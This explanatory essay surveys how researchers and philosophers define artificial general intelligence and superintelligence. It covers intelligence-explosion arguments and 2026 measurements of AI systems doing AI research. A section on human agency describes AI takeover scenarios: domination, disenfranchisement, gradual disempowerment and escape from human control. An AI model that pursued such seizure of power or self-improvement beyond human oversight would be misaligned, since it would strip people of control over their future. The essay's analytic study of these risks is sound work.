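# How futurists and philosophers define artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and whether such systems would displace human agency

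## Where the two terms come from and what a definition has to fix

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do a very wide range of mental work, usually at about the human level. Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field, whatever its physical make-up. Both definitions are rough, and researchers, company founders, futurists and philosophers attach their own conditions to each term. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival. Such an announcement can move company valuations, trigger or delay regulation, and change what states build or buy.

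The idea of superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who all asked what lies beyond human-level intelligence. The term "artificial general intelligence" has a more practical origin in a paper about war.

### From military planning to a book title

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns arms races. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories would let rival states multiply their arsenals within days and tempt each to strike first. Late in the paper, Gubrud discusses advanced AI as another possible cause of the same danger. Gubrud reasoned that people had always limited how much a country could produce and how hard it could fight, because they tire, make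 mistakes and resist senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit.

Gubrud set three conditions. The systems would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", they could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and commanders or managers could use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The definition emphasizes usefulness, and Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, so long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Gubrud also expected progress to continue past the human level. Even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably outdo people, since it would not get tired and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through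 twenty years of schooling.

The researchers who made the term common did not know of this paper. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI around 2002, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed unfair to a chess champion like Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

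Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006, and the editors wanted the title to serve as a common name for the research. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast their aim with "narrow AI", their term for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. They wrote that general intelligence had been the field's original goal, but that work on it had since gained the same reputation as work on perpetual motion machines. Their description asks for more than Gubrud's, because the program must not only solve complex problems in many domains but also run itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud wanted a substitute for human labour and did not care whether it was conscious,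 while Pennachin and Goertzel wanted an autonomous mind, so the term already had two meanings before the large AI companies took it up.

### Generality and level

How general an AI system is and how capable it is are measured on two separate scales. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) calls them generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and performance, how well it handles them. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the science writer George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Those models were barely articulate but general, since a user could ask them about almost anything.

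People often confuse the two scales. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or want to know whether the machine has a soul.

Breadth and performance are distinct scales, but nobody can measure breadth without first choosing a level of performance. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target performance, so raising the target shrinks the range. A program that writes passable essays on forty subjects and excellent ones on two is broad by the lower standard and narrow by the higher. Generality also comes in degrees, but Morris and colleagues sort systems into just two classes, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

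Humans are not at the top of that scale either. Pennachin and Goertzel describe human intelligence as "not all that general", because so much of it serves vision, movement and social life. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is framed as a familiar social situation. "Human-level" therefore refers to a particular mix of strengths and weaknesses, and a machine could match people overall without having the same mix.

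### Five choices behind one sentence

The definition "AGI is a machine that is better than humans at most tasks" is incomplete. Aguilera Briones examines a similar one, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", and finds that it does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort apply. It leaves a few other choices open too.

1. Whom must the machine beat? This is the comparison class. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so that a machine's written English competes with that of people fluent in English. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the well-educated individual as its standard and expressly rules out the pooled knowledge of all such individuals. One could also pick the best living specialist, or a large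 organisation.

2. Which tasks count, and how should anyone add them up? Gubrud had industry and war in mind, OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, and many researchers mean all mental tasks but no physical ones. An agreed list would still not settle whether brilliance in one place makes up for failure in another. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), "human-level" has neither an agreed spread of tasks nor an agreed way to combine abilities. Burnell and colleagues avoid a single total. They keep ten mental faculties apart and treat a score below the human median on any of them as a significant weakness.

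3. What is the unit of success? Performance is the usual answer. Murray Shanahan's definition turns on learning instead: the machine "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Others look for economic effects, and METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions thresholds of $100 billion in profits and of 10% growth in world output. Morris and colleagues object to any test that waits for deployment, because law or custom might keep a perfectly capable machine out of use. The philosopher David Roden, whose subject is posthumans more than AGI, asks about independence, that is, whether a being can keep going outside human society.

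4. How much time and help does each side get? Given long enough, a person can do anything a pocket calculator does. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work under the same instructions with the same tools, and they want testers to record speed, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that needs six hours. They would also test an AI system together with its built-in tools. They admit the awkward result, which is like deciding that a person grows more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

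5. Does it need a body, or an inner life? Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", which asks a machine to make coffee in a strange kitchen, calls for a robot. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill adds to a system's generality without being a requirement. They leave out consciousness too, partly because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine.

Whether a program outperforms people at "most tasks" depends on how the comparison is set up, even when the program stays the same. A program that drafts a lease in one minute could beat the median adult, who has never drafted one, and lose to the median property lawyer. The share of tasks it wins also depends on whether leases, wills and employment contracts count as three tasks or one. If tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them, cooking, cleaning and nursing count heavily, so the program needs hands. It doesn't need them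 if tasks are weighted by kinds of document. The lawyer's lead would grow with a week and a library to work with, but it might disappear if both were judged by quality per dollar.

Two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree over whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Some definitions suit a given purpose better than others. Someone forecasting wages has reason to count the labour that machines actually replace, while someone worried about a catastrophe has reason to ask what a machine could do before anyone deploys it. It is a mistake to show that a machine is AGI under a lenient definition and then draw conclusions that require a strict one.

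The definition of superintelligence has the same gaps. "Greatly exceeds" has no numerical threshold, and a machine that outthinks every individual might still be less capable than a research community or a large firm.

### Transhumanism and the two posthumanisms

Many people who write about superintelligence also hold views about what should become of the human species, and the names for those views are easy to confuse.

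Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go far beyond present human capacities. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher borrows the philosopher David Pearce's summary that transhumanists want super-longevity, super-intelligence and super well-being. Danaher also cites Roden's observation that transhumanists tend to prize what humanists have always prized in people, such as reason and autonomy, and want more of it.

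In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) describes speculative posthumanism as the claim that our descendants might one day stop being human because of "a history of technical alteration". The claim is not a recommendation. "Descendants" covers artificial intelligences and uploaded minds as well as children. Roden chose "alteration" over "enhancement" because the result might be better than us, worse, or beyond our power to judge. Bostrom, by contrast, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, far above what any present human could reach without new technology.

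Critical posthumanism, a current in the humanities, rejects the picture, associated with Descartes, of the human as a unified, rational, self-governing subject who stands apart from the world. Critical posthumanists deny that people were ever like that. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, objects to the "hubris" of treating humans as radically different from other animals and from technical objects. Critical posthumanists often scoff at plans to upload minds because, in their view, such plans assume a detachable self that does not exist. Their argument does not depend on whether anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

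### Human agency and four ways to displace it

Human agency is people's power to make choices that affect how their own lives and the long-run future go. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps make this exact by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. By this definition, someone who chooses freely but cannot achieve their goals lacks control, and so does someone who lives comfortably on terms that others chose. Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to someone and is always held at some level, so one group can keep it while another loses it.

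It makes a large difference whether the loss of agency is measured in individual lives or across a whole civilisation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, describes a loss within individual lives: people hand key decisions to AI systems and end up feeling disempowered, mentally enfeebled or unable to shape a fulfilling life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers the possibility that a civilisation's people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over its future. The second loss can occur without the first, since a person might choose a home, a partner and a pastime more freely than anyone in history and still have no say in what becomes of the species.

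*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also separates the amount of agency from its permanence. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ measures people's influence at time $t$, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability, in a given scenario, that people avoid permanently losing their influence. $H_{\text{agency}}$ can be low while $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is high if people still have a realistic way to regain influence. A high $H_{\text{agency}}$ does not require people to supervise every action a machine takes.

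Writers who fear or hope that machines will displace human agency mean at least four different things by it. The most familiar is seizure, in which machines take power against people's will. Chin and colleagues summarise an account by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes between domination, where AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key part in determining humanity's future.

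People could also be disenfranchised without anyone seizing power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as economies, cultures and states come to need them less and drift away from what they want. This doesn't require an AI that seeks power. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it, and that systems far below superintelligence could cause this.

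In willing succession, people deliberately hand over the future to machines because they regard the machines as worthy heirs. Those who choose this exercise their agency, perhaps for the last time. People who object, and people not yet born, would lose their say just as they would in a seizure of power.

Finally, the machines might leave human society. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) describes posthumans as agents that have withdrawn from human social systems through some technological change. Roden's wide sense of "human" covers a robot that exists only because it serves human purposes, but not one that could keep itself going without serving them. Such a departure need not deprive people of anything, and any loss would depend on how much they had come to rely on the machines that left and on what those machines did next.

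## Superintelligence as an intellect far above the best human minds

The early definitions of AGI set the threshold at or near the human level. I. J. Good had set a much higher one more than thirty years before Gubrud wrote the oldest of these definitions. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

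### Good's machine and its proviso

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This sets the standard at the cleverest individual, which is much stricter than the median adult or the skilled worker. Because the machine must excel at all intellectual activities, no chess program could qualify, however strong. Good did not quantify "far surpass" or require consciousness, although he wondered whether a machine with chemical neurons might feel pain.

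Among the intellectual activities is the design of machines, and the rest of the argument follows from that:

1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first one. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself.
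5. Its successor can do the same, and so can each one after that. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Good did not spell out the fourth step, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied in *The Singularity*. Even so, the argument establishes only that each machine can be better than its maker, not how much better.

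Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Gizmodo has pointed out, people who quote the passage almost always drop this condition, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The condition is awkward because people would need the machine's advice to control it, so it would have to be cooperative before they controlled it. Good was blunter in a 1959 passage reproduced on the quotation page *Irving John Good*. He expected the explosion to end in utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

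Good also valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world he put at at least £100 billion. He was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. He thought that once anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only twice as much, and that one would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

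### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge thought Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not addressed its consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

Vinge's argument starts from differences in problem-solving speed. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals over generations, while people can test them in their heads, often thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests far faster still would stand to us roughly as we stand to other animals, and developments that people had expected to take a million years might arrive within a century. Human forecasts would then fail. Vinge called that point the Singularity and wrote that the human era would end shortly after it. The era could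 end in extinction, but Vinge thought it perhaps more frightening that minds of about human ability might survive as components of larger ones.

Vinge did not assume that the superior mind would be a computer program. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely joined to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought joining people to computers was probably easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He said he would be surprised if a superhuman mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected hardware progress to level off early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips.

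### Bostrom's wordings

Most writers now start from Nick Bostrom's definition, which he revised several times. Bostrom (1997) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost any field. He counted social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science, so a machine that was only a brilliant scientist would not qualify. The following August, he used the phrase "greatly outperforms" in *FAQ*, a draft answering common questions about transhumanism, and said for the first time that a superintelligence might or might not be conscious (Bostrom, 1998).

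*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), the October revision of the 1997 paper, keeps the point about consciousness and excludes companies and the scientific community from the definition. They do things that no individual can do, but they are not intellects, and one human brain outperforms them in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom later wrote a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), and his 2014 book of the same name made the term widely known.

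| Version | Margin | Compared with | Range | What Bostrom leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | much smarter | the best human brains | practically every field | material |
| 1998, both texts | much smarter, or greatly outperforms | the best human brains | practically every field | material and consciousness |
| 2009 | vastly outperforms | the best human brains | every significant cognitive domain | how closely the design copies a brain |
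| 2014 | greatly exceeds | humans | virtually all domains of interest | material and consciousness |

Taken literally, the 2014 wording sets a lower bar, since a machine could meet it by greatly exceeding people in general while only just beating the best specialists. Someone also has to decide which domains are "of interest". Because the definition doesn't specify what the intellect must be made of, it could include a machine with no experiences or, importantly for transhumanists, a human brain with extra circuitry.

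The arguments that such an intellect is possible apply however it is defined. Bostrom attributes humanity's position on Earth to its brains, and regards brain power as arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Machines have clear advantages over brains. An artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and a copied machine mind starts with everything its predecessors knew, while a child has to learn from scratch. Better mental architecture might matter more than speed or copying, although nobody can predict much about it. Chalmers adds that evolution is unlikely to have just reached the upper limit of possible intelligence with humans.

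Chalmers says such an intellect could cure all known diseases and end poverty, and in the same paragraph says it could end the human race. According to Bostrom's 1998 draft, transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, either by gradually augmenting their brains or by uploading their minds to computers.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity," a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity," a mind of a better kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which may not reach one human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. Bostrom adopted the distinction under the names weak and strong superintelligence, but warned that it might not be clear-cut.

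In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. These two match weak and strong superintelligence, respectively, fairly well. The third form, collective superintelligence, is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. This is slightly inconsistent with the 1998 text, which did not count organisations as intellects. Present firms and research communities still fall short of the 2014 standard, because they are among the current systems that a collective superintelligence must outperform.

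Speed is the only form of superintelligence whose advantage over a human mind can be calculated. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do 8 million hours of thinking in an eight-hour day. That is a little over 900 years of continuous thought, or 4,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

The figure holds only if the mind never has to wait. It would wait about 114 years of its own time for a chemical reaction that takes an hour. Extreme speed would therefore help enormously with proofs and programs, but much less with drug trials or building a chip factory. The million is also a figure for single components, and a whole mind made from them might run slower.

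### Chalmers's route from AI to AI++

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He works with three grades. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for IEET that Chalmers would not define any of the three. The published paper has the definitions.)

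1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of resources, lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so the argument holds whether or not the machines have any inner life.

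Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave as a person does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and faster. Some philosophers deny that any computer program could do what a brain does. Chalmers replies that the argument does not need a conventional computer, only an artificial system that works on the same principles as the brain. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

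The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving how people conceive does not make their children more intelligent. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is more extendible, because once a learning algorithm has produced a human-level system, its designers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thinks that even a non-extendible method would help researchers find an extendible one. An opponent of the premise has to hold that human intelligence lies at a peak, or that we can build minds as intelligent as our own but no more intelligent.

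The third premise is Good's explosion, and it needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let $G_n$ be the ability of the $n$th system in the chain, with $G_0$ for its human makers, and let $\delta$ be the ratio by which the first machine exceeds them. If the thesis holds, every system can make a successor at least $\delta$ times as able as itself, and so

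$$G_n \ge \delta^n G_0.$$

With $\delta = 1.1$, a gain of 10% per generation, the chain passes a hundred times the human level at the 49th generation. The thesis has to hold only until the chain reaches that level.

Chalmers points out that $G$ does not have to be intelligence, which helps answer readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It could be programming ability, provided that better programmers can make still better programmers. The explosion would then be in programming ability, and other abilities would rise only if they are correlated with it. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with it than that happiness would. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that people, or the machines, would choose not to continue.

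### Does each round help the next one enough?

How far self-improvement raises ability depends on the size of each successive gain. The table shows the total points added under three different rules for the later rounds, if the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability.

| Each gain compared with the one before | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 19.4 | 19.98 | just under 20 |
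| The same size | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.1 times as large | 61 | 159 | 573 |

Under the halving rule, the machine can improve itself forever without adding more than 20. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same objection to the idea of a technological singularity, arguing that a system might improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence. Chalmers considered a similar case, in which gains keep halving from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Those gains compound to about 21%, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person. The table also shows that early results reveal little. After five rounds, steady gains total 50 and accelerating gains total 61, a difference that benchmark noise could easily hide.

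In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks something like the halving rule is much more likely. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come near human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing by several orders of magnitude. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

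Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but they needed vastly more people and money to do it because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad attributes this decline to the difficulty of the problems, not to the researchers, so handing the work to machines would not fix it.

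He also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth does not speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, power stations and factories, and a delay in any of them delays the rest. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

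Chalmers offered little direct evidence for proportionality. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability. Both replies seem right, and the Turing example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations.

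Diminishing returns do not settle the matter, though, because AI research could also multiply the researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard economic model. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI systems that do research, and hold their computing power fixed. If they become twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research labour. Progress then follows

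$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta},$$

where $k$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help (at most 1, because they get in each other's way), and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the exponent is above 1 and growth outpaces every exponential. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.4$ the exponent is 1.3. With $\beta = 0.9$ it is 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential.

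Thorstad's figures on drugs and chips are evidence that $\beta$ is well above zero, but they do not show that it is at least as large as $\lambda$ in AI research, which they would have to do to rule out an explosion. Ord points out, however, that the model describes an explosion of labour. More and cheaper researchers of the same quality would not yet amount to a superior mind.

Ord's own contribution is to analyze how long each round of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time ($T_n$ for the $n$th round). In the model above, an exponent greater than 1 sends $A$ to infinity by a fixed date. Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, this happens only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. For example, if the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into four years.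 If rounds can't be shorter than some minimum length, $A$ can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however fast the gains grow.

Ord thinks each round of self-improvement very likely has a minimum length, since training a model or designing a chip takes time. He sketches an intelligence explosion that speeds up as machines replace people in the process, continues as fast exponential growth, and finally levels off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence for lack of better chips, algorithms or training data.

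This rules out a literal singularity, which few people working on the subject believed in. It doesn't refute Chalmers's conclusion, because reaching AI++ requires only a finite gain in intelligence. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. That would take more than 24 years at six months per generation, or less than a year at one week per generation.

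Both camps also face the difficulty of how to measure intelligence. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, and cites chess and Go, where exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the usual measure of a player's strength. If intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, he notes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, and Ord observes that the same progress in chess is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had conceded that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. So a claim that returns are diminishing, or that they are not, means little unless its proponent names the scale and explains why it matters.

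### What AI systems added to AI research in 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of developing other AI systems. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna from a fairly loose prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. According to the same report, Anthropic said in early June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in such work, but that full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened.

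The best measurement of research judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* defines research taste as the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tests experiment design and interpretation on eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test only propose experiments and draw conclusions, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip and 120 hours in total. The 24 human experts, recruited from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, worked under the same limits with the same coding system. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

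Jaffe and Sherburn mainly measure how much computing time a model needs to match an expert's score. A model that takes 20 hours where the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the eight tasks represent research at the leading companies.

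Their second measure, which compares the quality of the final result with the expert's regardless of computing time, gives less support to the idea of an explosion. On that measure, progress has not accelerated, and the doubling time has been 14.6 months throughout the period since 2023. The models have rapidly become quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of their answers has improved at the same pace as before. The tasks also favour machines somewhat, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with clear scores and quick feedback.

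The test did not measure the first part of research taste, picking good problems, because Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen each problem and how to score it. If machines greatly speed up the search for answers but barely speed up the choice of problems, Thorstad's bottleneck applies, and the overall gain depends on how much of the work is choosing problems.

The multiplier also does not measure Chalmers's $\delta$. Measuring $\delta$ would require knowing how much of a system's improvement over its predecessor came from the predecessor having designed it. Human researchers built the models on Jaffe and Sherburn's three-month trend, and the help they got from earlier models varied from one release to the next. A trend this steep could come from the early rounds of an intelligence explosion or from people working hard with good tools.

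## Definitions built to be measured

Chalmers and Thorstad disagreed about how fast machine intelligence would grow, but they had no agreed scale for measuring it. Some researchers have built a scale into their definitions, so that a test can score a machine or settle whether it is AGI. These scales measure very different things: goals achieved, speed of learning, performance on tests of human ability, and paid work.

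### Goals achieved in every possible environment

The most abstract of these definitions comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed psychologists' definitions and concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in "a wide range of environments". They then turned that idea into a formula that doesn't refer to people.

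An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. It then sees the coins and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess or 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. With biased coins, an intelligent agent would notice the bias after a while and change its guess. Almost any task fits this pattern, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns a reward.

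The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule that takes it from everything that has happened so far to its next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, which the formula represents by the probabilities of each observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sum runs over all of them.
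- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
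- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.

The weights are necessary because a finite total cannot be shared equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under these weights, agents that favour simple explanations tend to do well.

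Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it does nothing useful in any environment except chess. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter defined earlier. AIXI starts by assigning each computable environment $\mu$ a probability of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. It revises those probabilities after each observation, then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

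### The reference machine

Suppose only two environments exist, X and Y, and the shortest programs for them take 2 bits and 5 bits. Their weights are $2^{-2} = 0.25$ and $2^{-5} = 0.03125$. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y scores $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.03125 \times 0.1 = 0.228$. The table compares this agent with a second one, first with these program lengths and then with the two lengths swapped.

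| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X takes 2 bits and Y takes 5 | Score if X takes 5 bits and Y takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

Agent A wins under the original lengths and loses badly under the swapped ones, although neither agent has changed. A different reference machine could cause such a swap, because a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. For example, a language designed for handling lists allows shorter programs for environments full of lists.

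Legg and Hutter describe $K$ as nearly independent of the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a suitable interpreter program, so changing machines adds at most the length of the interpreter to any description. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter in a long description, but they matter much more here because $K$ is an exponent in the weights. In the toy case, a shift of 3 bits changes a weight eightfold, and a shift of 100 bits would change it by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

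Hutter later helped prove how serious the problem is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a reference machine on which one particular environment has a very short program. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, such as doing nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates from it. On this machine, doing nothing earns nearly the highest possible score. The same construction works for any policy that a computer can carry out.

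The construction can also make AIXI score poorly. If AIXI takes its starting probabilities from this machine, it predicts disaster from any departure from the policy, so it never departs and never gets evidence that the prediction is wrong. When its intelligence is measured with a different machine, this version of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

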